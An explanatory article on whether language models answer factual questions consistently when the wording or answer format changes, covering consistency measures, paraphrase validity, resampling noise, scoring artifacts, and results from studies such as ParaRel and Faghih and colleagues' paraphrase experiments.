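# Do language models give the same factual answer when the question is reworded or reformatted?

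## What it means for an answer to survive rewording

A large language model, a computer program that predicts text, may answer a factual question correctly in one wording and wrongly in another. Researchers study this problem under the name of consistency. *Measuring and Improving Consistency in Pretrained Language Models* (Elazar, Kassner and colleagues, 2021) defines a model as consistent if its behaviour stays the same when its input changes in form but keeps its meaning. Consistency matters for testing because a benchmark (a fixed set of test questions) usually puts each question in only one wording. It also matters in ordinary use because two people who want the same information rarely type the same sentence.

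The Scottish painter Anne Redpath died in Edinburgh. A model might complete the sentence "Anne Redpath passed away in" with "Edinburgh" and the sentence "Anne Redpath's life ended in" with "London", an example that Hagström, Saynova and colleagues (2023) give in *The Effect of Scaling, Retrieval Augmentation and Form on the Factual Consistency*. Someone testing a model on this fact could ask for it in at least four ways:

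| Way of asking | Prompt | Correct response |
|---|---|---|
| Direct question | In which city did Anne Redpath die? | Edinburgh |
| Reworded question | Anne Redpath's life ended in which city? | Edinburgh |
| Multiple choice | In which city did Anne Redpath die? (A) London (B) Edinburgh (C) Glasgow (D) Paris | B |
| True/false statement | Anne Redpath died in Edinburgh. True or false? | True |

The direct and reworded questions belong to one paraphrase set, a group of wordings that ask for the same information. The multiple-choice and true/false items change the response format, the form in which the model must answer. "Edinburgh", "B" and "True" are different strings, but here they all express the same substantive answer, the claim that Redpath died in Edinburgh.

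Answers in some formats rule out fewer possibilities than answers in others. In *Improving Cross-Format Robustness in Language Models with Multi-Format Training*, Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2026) rewrote 11,842 multiple-choice items as true/false statements, fill-in-the-blank sentences and open questions. They built each true/false statement from one of the original options, right or wrong. A model that correctly rejects "Anne Redpath died in London" has ruled out only one city.

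Free-text answers can be scored too strictly or too leniently. Elazar and colleagues count two different cities as contradictory birthplaces, but not a city and the country it is in. However, their scoring compares exact strings, and Hagström and colleagues point out that the permitted birthplaces include both "Glasgow" and "Scotland", so a model can be marked inconsistent for giving two true answers. Other scoring schemes are too lenient. *The Curious Case of Factual (Mis)Alignment between LLMs' Short- and Long-Form Answers* (2025) treats two answers as aligned if both are right or both are wrong. Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Same Question, Different Answers*, label each answer to a factual question correct, incorrect or not attempted, and compare the labels. Under either scheme, a model that answers "London" and then "Glasgow" counts as consistent if both answers are wrong.

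### How a model arrives at an answer

A language model takes a text and assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, illustrate this with the opening "So long and thanks for" and a vocabulary cut down to four words. The network gives each word a raw score: 1.2 for "all", 0.9 for "the", 0.1 for "your" and −0.5 for "that". The softmax function raises *e* to the power of each score and divides each result by their sum, giving probabilities of 0.44, 0.33, 0.15 and 0.08. The model picks a token, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation.

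The probability of a longer answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the tokens before it. If "Charles" has probability 0.5 and "Darwin" has probability 0.9 after "Charles", then "Charles Darwin" has probability 0.45. Researchers usually use the logarithm of the probability, called the log-probability, because it turns products into sums. In this example, −0.69 plus −0.11 gives −0.80. Log-probabilities are never above zero, and a string is more probable the closer its log-probability is to zero. A tester can get an answer without having the model write anything by comparing the log-probabilities of "Edinburgh" and "London" after the same prompt and taking the higher.

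When the model writes, a decoding rule chooses each token using the model's probabilities. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token, so the same model given the same text produces the same string every time. Sampling draws a token at random in proportion to its probability. A setting called temperature adjusts these probabilities by dividing every raw score before the softmax. Lower temperatures favor the most probable tokens, and higher ones make the probabilities more even. In Jurafsky and Martin's four-word example, the probability of "all" rises from 0.44 at temperature 1 to 0.59 at 0.5 and 0.95 at 0.1, while at temperature 10 each word has a probability close to 0.25.

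Sampling therefore produces resampling noise, which is variation in the answer when exactly the same prompt runs again. If "Edinburgh" has a probability of 0.44 and "London" 0.33, a model sampling at temperature 1 will write "London" about one time in three, even without rewording. Faghih and colleagues decode deterministically so that any difference between two answers must come from the wording. However, greedy decoding shows only which answer is most probable. A rewording that moves six points of probability from "Edinburgh" to "London" leaves them at 0.38 and 0.39 and reverses the printed answer, whereas a fall in the top answer's probability from 0.95 to 0.60 leaves the printed answer unchanged. Most chat systems sample, so a deterministic test isolates the effect of wording but doesn't quite reproduce what users see.

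How a tester can question a model also depends on how the model was trained. A base model has only been pretrained, which means it has learned to predict the next token in a very large body of text. It continues whatever text it receives, so testers often give it an unfinished sentence instead of a question. An instruction-tuned model is trained further on instructions paired with suitable responses, and usually, in a last stage, to produce responses that people preferred. Much of the early work on rewording used masked language models, an older type that fills a gap in a sentence using the words on both sides. BERT is the best-known example.

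A reasoning model writes out a long chain of intermediate steps before its final answer, which depends on those steps as well as on the question. Faghih and colleagues tested six sizes of the Qwen 3 model, from 0.6 to 32 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the network), with and without this reasoning. On average across two sets of factual questions and two sets of mathematics problems, reasoning raised accuracy and made the answers more consistent across wordings, though they still varied considerably. The newest models in the study date from 2025, and its numbers should not be applied to later models without new tests.

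### When two wordings ask the same thing

A changed answer counts against a model only if the question stayed the same, and linguists do not agree on what that requires. *Task-Oriented Paraphrase Analytics* (2024) finds no universally accepted definition of a paraphrase. On the strict view, two texts must have identical meaning. A common test is entailment in both directions, which *Paraphrase Identification with Deep Learning* (2022) explains as a reader being able to infer each text from the other. "In which city did Anne Redpath die?" and "Anne Redpath's life ended in which city?" pass this test, but "Where did Anne Redpath die?" is not equivalent to either, because "Scotland" or "at home" would also answer it.

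Bhagat and Hovy (2013), in *What Is a Paraphrase?*, call two sentences quasi-paraphrases if they convey approximately the same meaning in different words. Most linguistic work uses "paraphrase" in this looser sense. "Their buses seat 40 students" and "their buses cram in 40 students" qualify, although the speaker of the second plainly disapproves. Bhagat and Hovy list 25 operations that produce quasi-paraphrases, from swapping synonyms to replacing an action with its likely result. One example of the latter is changing "Google is in talks to buy YouTube" to "Google bought YouTube". Treating those two sentences as equivalent would be a mistake in a test of factual knowledge, because either can be true while the other is false, though it may be acceptable in a system that groups news stories by topic.

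Tests of language models mostly sit between these poles. Elazar and colleagues adopt the term quasi-paraphrase but keep a tight rein on it. Their ParaRel collection has 328 sentence patterns for 38 relations, such as "*X* premiered on *Y*" beside "*X* originally aired on *Y*". Experts reviewed all of them, and annotators who checked a sample agreed with the experts on 95.5% of the paraphrases. Faghih and colleagues aim at strict equivalence by automatic means:

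1. GPT-4.1-mini rewrites each question several times.
2. A filter throws out rewrites that share 80% or more of their words with the original.
3. GPT-4.1-mini judges whether the rewrite asks for exactly the same information.
4. A separate model tests for entailment in both directions.

Human annotators checked about 1,250 of the surviving pairs and agreed with the procedure in 92.4% of cases for grade-school mathematics problems and 98.0% for TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions.

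That leaves a few pairs in a hundred in doubt, which is a lot for models whose answers rarely change. When Faghih and colleagues required a second judge model to approve every rewritten mathematics problem, human agreement rose to about 97.7%. They then counted how often the answer to the original wording differed in correctness from the model's most common answer across the set. With GPT-5 as second judge, the figure for GPT-3.5 hardly moved from 13%, but it fell from 3.1% to 2.0% for GPT-4.1, from 2.7% to 1.4% for GPT-4.1-mini, and from 2.9% to 2.1% for GPT-4o. They reasonably conclude that their overall pattern survives stricter filtering. But for the two GPT-4.1 models, the filtering removed between a third and a half of the measured disagreement. It also removed some harmless paraphrases and made the sets smaller, so the doubtful paraphrases may not account for the whole drop.

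Two wordings can have the same meaning but signal different things. "Did Anne Redpath die in London?" and "Anne Redpath died in London, didn't she?" are semantically equivalent in the sense that they have the same correct answer, which is no. They are not pragmatically equivalent (alike in what they convey in conversation), because "didn't she?" signals that the speaker expects a yes. Conversely, "I want some fresh air" and "Could you open the window?" can serve the same purpose, but *Paraphrasing, textual entailment, and semantic similarity above word level* (2022) classes them as non-paraphrases because their meanings differ.

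A model that answers "no" to the neutral question about London and "yes" to the leading one has made an error, since where Redpath died does not depend on what the speaker expects. But the likely cause is different from when a model changes its answer between "passed away" and "life ended", and a test that mixes the two kinds of rewording doesn't show which one caused the error. In Faghih and colleagues' procedure, the judge must check that both questions carry the same assumptions, which should exclude leading questions. Some of the rewrites deliberately take on a tone, such as "confident" or "supportive", so some pragmatic differences probably remain.

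### Stable, known, believed

Suppose a model answers "Edinburgh" however it is asked where Redpath died. We would need further evidence to conclude that the model knows where she died, and separate evidence to go from there to the conclusion that it believes she died in Edinburgh.

An answer that stays the same across wordings can still be wrong. Elazar and colleagues compared their models with a trivial program that always gives the most common answer for each relation, regardless of the question's subject. Its answers agree across wordings 100% of the time, but its accuracy is 23.1%. *KScope* (2025) rates consistency and correctness separately. It looks at which answers stand out in the model's probabilities for a question, and classifies the model's knowledge as consistent and correct only if a single answer stands out and is right. If no answer stands out, it classifies the knowledge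 as absent.

An unstable answer also doesn't show that the model never learned the fact. Faghih and colleagues argue that a single correct answer in free text is strong evidence of learning, because a question about a city has thousands of possible answers and a blind guess would almost never be right. On that reasoning, the model that writes "Edinburgh" after "passed away in" and "London" after "life ended in" has learned where Redpath died but fails to produce it under one of the wordings. One possible cause is unidiomatic wording. ParaRel includes the pattern "expired at", which is seldom followed by a city in English, and Hagström and colleagues found that unidiomatic wordings of this kind affected the consistency of every model they tested. Elazar and colleagues found that, on facts the larger BERT model got right under at least one wording, its answers still differed for 34.8% of the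 pairs of wordings.

The argument from blind guessing is weaker than it looks, though, because models do not guess blindly. The trivial program, choosing from a restricted list of answers, was right nearly a quarter of the time. A model that knew only that Redpath was a Scottish painter could do well by naming Edinburgh. In closed formats the argument fails. Liu and colleagues report that GLM4-9B, a model with nine billion parameters, solved 76.7% of their items in at least one of four formats and 12.1% in all four, where solving means answering at least two of three wordings correctly. Coin tosses would solve half of the true/false versions by that rule, so the 76.7% is not a sound estimate of what the model has learned. *Hallucination-R1* (2026) is more cautious about cases where a model answers the original question correctly but fails on a paraphrase. It grants that there is no easy way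 to determine directly whether a model knows a fact, and uses such failures as a practical signal that the model may know the fact, but not reliably.

Philosophers commonly treat knowledge as true, well-supported belief, so saying that a model knows the capital of France would imply that it has a belief. *Are language models rational?* (2024) argues that a correct answer isn't enough to show this, because the model may lack an internal state for which being false would be a defect. Other papers look at behaviour instead. *Evaluating Language Model Character Traits* (2024) follows the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel in looking at whether a model consistently affirms a claim when asked about it directly, but warns that answers to questions give only limited evidence of belief. *Do Language Models Have Beliefs?* (2021) treats belief as a matter of degree and uses agreement between paraphrases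 as one of its measures. For small models, it found 69.5% agreement on one set of facts and 25.8% on another.

A stored belief is a lasting internal state that represents a claim as true and guides the model's answers across wordings. Consistent answers alone are not enough for belief. Otherwise, a trivial program that gives the same city for every birthplace question would believe that everyone was born there. Whether language models have stored beliefs is disputed, and agreement between answers is only one kind of evidence on the question.

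## How agreement across wordings is measured

Suppose a tester asks a model the question about Anne Redpath in five wordings. The model answers "London" to the original benchmark wording, and answers the other four with "Edinburgh" three times and "don't know" once. Its score on this question can be anything from zero to full marks, depending on the measure.

Pairwise agreement, which many papers call consistency, is the share of pairs of wordings that receive the same answer. A set of *n* wordings contains *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs, so five wordings make ten. If three of the five receive the answer "Edinburgh" and the other two answers differ from it and from each other, three pairs match and pairwise agreement is 3/10. Elazar and colleagues calculate pairwise agreement for each relation, such as place of birth, and then average over the relations, so a relation with few facts has the same weight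 as one with many.

Pairwise agreement does not depend on which answer is right. The table adds the measures that do, using Faghih and colleagues' symbols. The last column shows 1 if the Redpath question counts toward the measure and 0 if it does not.

| Measure | Symbol | Share of questions for which … | Redpath question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single-wording accuracy | A_orig | the answer to the original wording is correct | 0 |
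| Average accuracy | A_dist | (mean share of wordings with a correct answer) | 3/5 |
| Majority-answer accuracy | A_MV | the most common label is "correct" | 1 |
| All-wordings accuracy | A_strict | every answer is correct | 0 |
| Any-wording accuracy | A_any | at least one answer is correct | 1 |
| Mismatch rate | none | the original wording's label differs from the most common label | 1 |
| Non-determinism rate | P(ND) | the set has at least two different labels | 1 |

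The definitions of these measures partly determine their order. If each correct answer scores 1 and every other answer 0, then for a single question A_strict is the lowest score in the set, A_dist is the mean and A_any is the highest. A_strict therefore can't exceed A_orig or A_dist, and A_any can't fall below them. Faghih and colleagues report that A_strict < A_orig ≈ A_dist < A_any across their models. Apart from the absence of ties, the only empirical finding in this ordering is that A_orig and A_dist are close.

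Two flip rates measure how often answers change in each direction. Of the questions a model answers correctly in the original wording, P(¬A_para | A_orig) is the share for which the majority across paraphrases is not correct. Of the questions it misses in the original wording, P(A_para | ¬A_orig) is the share for which the majority is correct. Suppose a model gets 60 of 100 questions right in their original wording. If 10% of those 60 flip to wrong and 15% of the other 40 flip to right, six questions flip each way, so accuracy stays at 60% although 12 questions have flipped. Faghih and colleagues found cases of this kind, including one in which accuracy did not change and the mismatch rate was 23%.

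Their closest equivalent to pairwise agreement is the IID-mismatch rate (IID means "independent and identically distributed"), which is 1 minus the sum of the squared label shares. For the Redpath question it is 1 − (0.6² + 0.2² + 0.2²) = 0.56, whereas seven of the ten pairs, or 0.70, disagree. The IID figure is lower because it includes draws that pair a wording with itself, which always agree. This difference matters in small sets and shrinks as sets grow.

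### The effect of adding wordings

Suppose a question has five wordings, and a model has a 0.8 chance of answering each one correctly, independently of the others. The chance that it answers all five correctly is 0.8⁵, or about 0.33. The chance that it answers at least one correctly is 1 − 0.2⁵, which is over 0.99.

| Wordings tried | Average accuracy | All-wordings accuracy | Any-wording accuracy |
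|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 2 | 0.80 | 0.64 | 0.96 |
| 5 | 0.80 | 0.33 | over 0.99 |
| 10 | 0.80 | 0.11 | over 0.99 |

The model is the same in every row, so the gap between the last two columns grows from zero to almost 0.9 only because the tester tried more wordings. The share of sets with at least two labels grows for the same reason. Pairwise agreement avoids this problem because its expected value is the same for any number of wordings above one. In this example, with "correct" and "incorrect" as the only labels, that value is 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68.

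Faghih and colleagues call the difference between A_any and A_strict the reliability gap, and treat A_any as an approximate upper bound on what the model has learned. That reading is risky because lucky guesses also raise A_any. A model with a one-in-ten chance of guessing correctly on each wording would reach an A_any of 41% with five wordings and 65% with ten. A high A_any is good evidence of knowledge only if lucky guesses are much rarer than one in ten.

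The gap is still informative because a model's results on different wordings of a question are not independent. A model that answers 80% of questions correctly in every wording, and the rest wrongly in every wording, has an all-wordings accuracy and an any-wording accuracy of 0.80, so its gap is zero however many wordings the tester tries. The independent model in the table has the same average accuracy but a gap of 0.67 at five wordings. The gap therefore reflects how much a model's success varies within questions. Two gaps are comparable only if the sets of wordings are the same size, which is hard to guarantee when paraphrases are filtered. In Faghih and colleagues' grade-school mathematics test, questions had 8.44 paraphrases on average under the original filter, and 4.37 or 7.30 under the two stricter ones. To make gaps comparable, a tester could draw the same number of wordings for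 every question, or plot both accuracies against the number tried.

Elazar and colleagues infer from failures across all wordings that the models they tested have not stored a large part of the facts. Even BERT-large, their best model on this measure, gave the right answer under at least one wording for only 65.7% of the facts, with more than eight wordings per relation on average. Failure under every wording is better evidence when many have been tried, but an untried wording might always succeed.

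### What the labels hide

For factual questions, Faghih and colleagues calculate all their measures from the labels "correct", "incorrect" and "not attempted", so two different wrong answers count as agreement. A change from "London" to "don't know" counts as disagreement, although the two responses don't contradict each other.

The labels can also change the result of a majority vote. Suppose the correct answer is "Edinburgh" and the five answers are "Edinburgh", "Edinburgh", "London", "Glasgow" and "Paris". A_MV counts the question as wrong because three of the five labels are "incorrect", even though a vote over the answers would pick "Edinburgh".

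Abstentions can account for most of the measured instability. On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, the Qwen 3 model with 1.7 billion parameters had a mismatch rate of 21.8%. But it answered only 1.1% of the questions correctly in their original wording, and its majority label was "correct" for 0.6%. At most 1.7% of the questions can therefore involve a move into or out of "correct", so the other 20 points must be moves between wrong answers and abstentions. This change in behaviour matters to a user who would rather hear "don't know" than a false answer, but it isn't evidence that the model knows an answer under one wording and not under another.

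For mathematics problems, Faghih and colleagues also ran the analysis with a separate label for each different wrong number. Stronger models looked more stable when the only labels were "correct" and "incorrect", but the finer labels still showed variation in their answers. Factual questions could also have finer labels if answers that mean the same thing were grouped together, though someone would have to decide whether "Scotland" and "Edinburgh" belong in the same group.

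### Checking that the paraphrases are paraphrases

All of these measures assume that the question's meaning stayed the same. Faghih and colleagues check this with filters for word overlap, equivalence and two-way entailment, each of which requires choosing what to let through. The overlap filter divides the number of shared words by the length of the shorter text. The entailment model must give a score of at least 0.75 in both directions. For SimpleQA, human annotators agreed with the filtering outcome in 96.9% of cases.

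One weakness is that GPT-4.1-mini writes the paraphrases, judges whether they are equivalent, and helps grade the answers, while being one of the 13 models tested. Its own phrasing may suit it better than it suits the other models. Adding GPT-5 as a second judge makes the checking more independent, but GPT-4.1-mini still writes every paraphrase.

High agreement among annotators means little if they would approve almost anything. Elazar and colleagues guarded against this by mixing 61 false paraphrases, taken from other relations, with the 156 candidates that their annotators judged. The annotators answered as expected on 98.3% of these controls. In *UniArk*, Yang, He and colleagues (2024) used a similar check for ParaTrex, a collection of 1,526 sentence patterns that GPT-3.5 wrote for 40 relations. Eleven judges were about 97% accurate on the false paraphrases and 92% accurate on the true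 ones. Because a pattern from the wrong relation is easy to spot, these controls catch careless annotators but do not test whether careful ones would notice a slight shift in meaning.

Some paraphrases in ParaTrex subtly change the meaning of the original pattern. When each paraphrase was compared with its original using sentence embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning, two relations scored below 0.7 for similarity. The original pattern for one of them was "[X] plays [Y]". GPT-3.5 wrote the paraphrases using a description of the relation as well as the pattern, so they included a detail missing from the original, that Y is a musical instrument. A model that answers "football" to the original and "piano" to a paraphrase has responded sensibly to two different questions.

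Machine-written paraphrases vary widely in quality. In *Say It Another Way* (2025), the share that annotators accepted as valid ranged from 33.4% to 92.1%, depending on the type of rewrite and on whether GPT-4o or DeepSeek-V3.1 produced it. Some rejections were for reasons other than meaning. For example, one rewrite replaced "calm" with "pacify" to produce "pacify the NAME2 down", where NAME2 stands for a person, and one annotator rejected it as unrealistic while the other accepted it. *Same Patient, Different Words, Different Diagnosis?* (2026), which tests medical models, points out that an earlier framework for measuring consistency had no step to verify that its paraphrases kept their meaning.

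Faghih and colleagues describe their results as conservative lower bounds on instability, since real users vary their questions more than a filtered set does. This reasoning accounts for the variety of wordings but not for paraphrases that change a question's meaning, which raise the measured instability.

### Resampling noise and missing controls

Answers can vary a lot between runs of the same prompt. If a model gives one answer with probability 0.7 and another with probability 0.3, two runs will disagree 42% of the time. A study that runs each wording once at a temperature above zero would count all of this disagreement as an effect of wording.

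In *Small Models Exhibit Limited Answer Consistency in Repetition Trials*, Pinhanez, Cavalin and colleagues (2026) measured this noise directly. They asked a model each four-option question from MMLU-Redux, a general knowledge test, ten times at each of three temperatures. They counted a question as consistently answered if the model chose the same option at least nine of the ten times. They based this threshold on a calculation that a guesser would need a success rate of about 0.99 to reach it.

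| Model | Temperature 0.3 | Temperature 0.7 | Temperature 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B (base) | 53% | 25% | 11% |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 79% | 62% | 50% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B Instruct | 96% | 91% | 87% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 98% | 96% | 94% |

*Share of MMLU-Redux questions for which the model chose the same option in at least nine of ten runs.*

For Llama 3 8B Instruct, average accuracy fell only from 64.5% to 61.6% between the lowest and the highest temperature, while the share of consistently answered questions fell by 29 points. Paraphrase studies also report stable accuracy with unstable answers, but here the pattern appeared without any paraphrases. Consistent answers could also be wrong. At temperature 0.3, the same model chose a wrong option at least nine times out of ten for 22% of the questions.

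Greedy decoding removes this noise in principle. A tester who has to sample can run every wording several times and check whether answers differ more between wordings than between repeats of the same wording. Pinhanez and colleagues avoided commercial models because these services may store and reuse earlier responses. Reuse would make answers to an exactly repeated question look more consistent than they are, which would exaggerate the harm from rewording.

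Studies that change a question's wording to test for something else, such as gender bias, can also reach wrong conclusions if they lack controls. In *Compared to What?*, Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) changed the patient's gender in 919 questions from MedQA, a set of medical exam questions. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, changed its answer in 14.9% of cases. When they instead paraphrased one sentence and left the gender alone, the model changed its answer in 14.1% of cases. The difference was too small to distinguish from chance, so the first result alone does not show gender bias.

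Their proposed control is a paraphrase that changes about as much text as the edit under study. A language model rewrites the prompt, in up to 50 attempts, until the share of changed tokens is within half a percentage point of the target. They applied such controls to an earlier study that had found medical models sensitive to patients' gender and writing style. Only five of 120 tests were statistically significant, when about six would be expected by chance at a 5% threshold. The method can still detect real effects, since it found a clear gender bias in a task of guessing people's occupations from their biographies.

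Gender could still affect the medical answers even if changing it flips them as often as paraphrasing does. The two kinds of edit could change the answers to different questions, or gender could push answers consistently in one direction while paraphrasing changes them in no consistent direction. Flip rates also miss shifts in probability that leave the answer unchanged. Yang, Levy and colleagues therefore also compare the probabilities and estimate the direction of the change.

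### How much instability comes from the scoring

A scoring program that expects answers in one form may mark a correct answer wrong because the model phrased it differently. If a new prompt changes only the phrasing of the answer, this error makes the model look inconsistent even though it gave the same answer.

Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, argue that the scoring method accounts for much of the reported sensitivity to prompts. They tested seven models on six benchmarks with 12 prompt templates each, and scored the answers in two ways. The conventional method for multiple choice compares the log-probabilities of the options. In the alternative, the model writes a reply and a second language model, the judge, decides whether it matches the reference answer. On ARC-Challenge, a set of multiple-choice science questions, the accuracy of Google's Gemma 2 ranged from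 25% to 90% across templates under the conventional method, with a standard deviation of 28 points. Under the judge, the standard deviation was half a point. The average correlation between the rankings of four open models under different templates was 0.30 with the conventional method and 0.92 with the judge.

For multiple choice, this comparison changes both the scoring method and the form of the answer, because the judge scores a written reply while the conventional method never lets the model write one. Some of the improvement may therefore come from letting the model answer in its own words. The results on MATH, a set of mathematics problems, are cleaner evidence because the conventional scorer there also uses written answers and recognises equivalent expressions. Its rankings were about as stable as the judge's, so a careful program can evidently produce stable rankings without a judge.

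The study's templates mainly vary the instructions and the layout of the options. For SimpleQA, the question kept the same wording and only a preceding sentence changed, for example to "Showcase your insight by addressing the upcoming question." The study therefore does not show that rewording a factual question is harmless. Faghih and colleagues reworded the questions themselves and graded factual answers by meaning, accepting a label only if at least three of four judge models agreed on it. They still found many changes, which rigid matching cannot explain.

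Hua and colleagues' human check is also consistent with some instability. Annotators graded the answers to 50 questions per benchmark under all 12 templates. The answers were either all correct or all incorrect for 73% of the questions overall, 88% in SimpleQA, and 52% in GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. Hua and colleagues take this as evidence that templates have minimal impact, but one could equally say that correctness changed for more than a quarter of the questions. These readings are compatible because a question with one differing grade out of 12 counts as changed but still has 83% pairwise agreement. Overall, the 73% figure is compatible with pairwise agreement in correctness of 85% to 95%.

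Kang, Baek and colleagues report in *When Format Changes Meaning* that small changes of format still lead to different predictions, even in GPT-4o. They see this as a serious problem for reliability.

Judges are language models too, so they may also be sensitive to wording. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) gave two judges the same comparisons under two equivalent sets of instructions. GPT-4o-mini preferred the same response under both sets on eight of ten questions, and GPT-4.1-mini did so on seven. The sample is very small, and choosing the better of two responses is harder than checking an answer against a reference. For reference checking, Hua and colleagues got nearly the same accuracies on ARC-Challenge with GPT-4o-mini as the judge as with Gemini 2.0 Flash. Their judge also agreed closely with human annotators on most benchmarks, but less closely on questions about stories.

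Sometimes the reply falls outside the set of permitted answers. In *Paraphrase-Induced Output-Mode Collapse*, Liu and Meng (2026) gave five small models 150 requests and five rewritten versions of each, at temperature zero. When the rewritten requests called for a bare label or a single choice, the models often replied in conversational prose, and only about 22% of the replies contained the correct label as a whole word. Liu and Meng describe the other 78% or so as having drifted out of the answer space. But the two figures add up to 100%, so there is no separate category for replies that name a wrong label. Searching for the label would also miss a correct answer expressed in other words.

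Elazar and colleagues prevent such drift by letting a model choose only from a list of possible answers for each relation. Without the list, a model might complete "originally aired on" with "tv", which is reasonable English but doesn't name a channel. Restricting the choice makes the task easier, so they argue that consistency would be even lower without it. Any reply in prose is a failure when a program can only process a bare label, but a test of factual knowledge should count it as a failure only if the answer inside it has changed.

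## What experiments with reworded questions have found

In 2021, Elazar and colleagues tested seven masked language models, all versions of BERT, RoBERTa or ALBERT, on their ParaRel patterns. They put the subject of each fact into every pattern for its relation, and the model chose an answer from the list of permitted answers to fill the gap. The agreement figures cover only 31 of the 38 relations, because the other seven allow several right answers. For example, most countries border more than one country.

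BERT-large gave the right answer to the original pattern for 48.1% of the facts. Its pairwise agreement was 61.1%, the highest of the seven, and it was right under every pattern for 29.5% of the facts. The trivial program, which ignores the subject of the question and always names the relation's most common answer, also scores 23.1% on that last measure, only 6.4 points below BERT-large.

Agreement depended heavily on the kind of fact. BERT-large's answers agreed 92% of the time for capital cities and 44% for owners. The model completed "Adriaan Pauw was born in" with "Amsterdam", which is correct, and "Adriaan Pauw is native to" with "Madagascar". Even when two wordings shared their vocabulary and grammatical structure and differed only in details such as word order or tense, BERT-large gave different answers 21.3% of the time.

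### Larger models and models that search

Hagström and colleagues repeated the test in 2023 with two newer kinds of model, the LLaMA family of base models and Atlas, a much smaller model that retrieves 20 passages from Wikipedia before it answers. They first cleaned the data, which listed some facts twice and gave conflicting answers for others, such as both Sony and Nintendo as the maker of the SNES-CD games console. This left 21,830 facts in 30 relations.

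| Model | Accuracy in the original wording | Pairwise agreement | All-wordings accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-large | 48% | 60% | 29% |
| LLaMA, 7 billion parameters | 67% | 67% | 36% |
| LLaMA, 65 billion parameters | 75% | 71% | 43% |
| Atlas, 330 million parameters | 80% | 74% | 42% |
| Atlas, 880 million parameters | 81% | 77% | 47% |

Between BERT-large and the largest LLaMA, accuracy in the original wording rose by 27 points, but agreement rose by only 11. Dividing the last column by the first gives a rough estimate of the share of right answers that stayed right under every rewording. This share was 60% for BERT-large, 57% for the largest LLaMA and 58% for the larger Atlas. The newer models got many more facts right, but their right answers were about as likely to become wrong under some rewording. Awkward patterns such as "expired at" may account for part of this, since one bad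 pattern is enough to keep a fact from counting as right under all of them.

Atlas did well for its size, and Hagström and colleagues tested why. About half of the passages it retrieved for one wording also turned up for another. When they gave it the same relevant passages for every wording, its agreement rose from 74% to 79%. When the passages were the same but irrelevant, agreement fell to 61%, about the level Atlas reached with no passages. Relevant passages therefore help, but even when they were the same for every wording, Atlas gave different answers for about a fifth of the pairs of wordings. The comparison with LLaMA isolates the effect of retrieval less well than this experiment, because the two models also learned from different data.

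### Stable rankings and unstable answers

In *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs*, Lunardi, Della Mea and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o mini write five paraphrases of each of nearly 53,000 multiple-choice questions, keeping the answer options and their order the same. The questions came from six benchmarks covering science, general knowledge, common sense and reading comprehension. The researchers tested 34 models, including GPT-4o mini itself and many models from the Llama 3, Qwen 2.5, Mistral and Gemma families, with sizes from 560 million to more than 70 billion parameters.

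On average across the models, 15% to 30% of questions received more than one answer over the six wordings, depending on the benchmark. The ranking of the models hardly changed. Kendall's tau, which equals 1 when two rankings are identical, was above 0.9 on every benchmark. The original wordings were therefore reliable enough for choosing between two models, but a correct answer to one of them was a less reliable sign of how the model would answer a user asking the same question.

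Most models scored lower when questions were paraphrased. Lunardi and colleagues built 1,000 test sets by picking one of the six wordings at random for each question, then compared each model's original score with the middle half of its scores on those sets. On MMLU, which covers 57 subjects, the original score was above that range for 28 models, inside it for five and below it for one. These counts are better evidence of the direction of the change than of its size. A score averaged over thousands of questions varies very little between these sets, so a model's original score could be above the range even if paraphrasing lowered its score by only a fraction of a point.

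Among models with more than 15 billion parameters, the more accurate ones also kept their answers more often, with a correlation of 0.79. Among smaller models the correlation was −0.51. Lunardi and colleagues could not fully explain why the small models that changed their answers least were also wrong most often. One likely reason is that some of these models' answers did not depend on the question. Six of the small models scored within a percentage point of one another on every benchmark, always between 22% and 27%, which is what a model would score by choosing the same option number every time. Like the trivial program in ParaRel, such a model would give the same answer however the question was worded.

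Elazar and colleagues found a milder case. A small RoBERTa model trained on one million tokens had 37.1% agreement, higher than the larger versions trained on 10 million (29.8%) or 100 million (31.5%), although it was less accurate than either. Agreement can fall as a model starts to learn, because its answers can vary in more ways than when it knew almost nothing.

The paraphrases are a weak point of the study by Lunardi and colleagues, who left manual checks to future work. They argued that the paraphrases were sound partly because models gave more distinct answers as paraphrases were added. But adding a wording can never reduce the number of distinct answers to a question, so this pattern would appear with bad paraphrases too. They also instructed GPT-4o mini to complete sentence fragments in a natural way, which is risky for HellaSwag, one of the six benchmarks, because its task is to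 choose how an unfinished passage continues.

### How changes cancel out

Faghih and colleagues checked their paraphrases more carefully and let the models answer in free text. They tested 13 models: GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1-mini, Llama 3 8B, Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and the six sizes of Qwen 3. The questions came from two factual datasets, SimpleQA and TruthfulQA, and two mathematics datasets, GSM8K and MATH-500. The table gives results for seven of the models on TruthfulQA.

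| Model | Original wording | Average over wordings | All wordings | Any wording |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 1.7B | 16.9% | 18.3% | 7.0% | 37.4% |
| Llama 3 8B | 28.8% | 29.6% | 13.1% | 51.0% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 52.3% | 51.0% | 29.8% | 69.0% |
| GPT-4o | 56.6% | 55.8% | 40.2% | 72.2% |
| Qwen 3 32B | 65.2% | 61.3% | 44.1% | 75.5% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 70.6% | 68.2% | 48.9% | 82.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 76.3% | 73.7% | 58.5% | 85.7% |

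*Accuracy on TruthfulQA, without a separate reasoning step.*

The first two columns have similar values for every model, while the values in the last two differ widely. GPT-4.1 lost only 2.6 points on average when the wording changed, but Faghih and colleagues report that 21% of its paraphrase sets contained more than one label.

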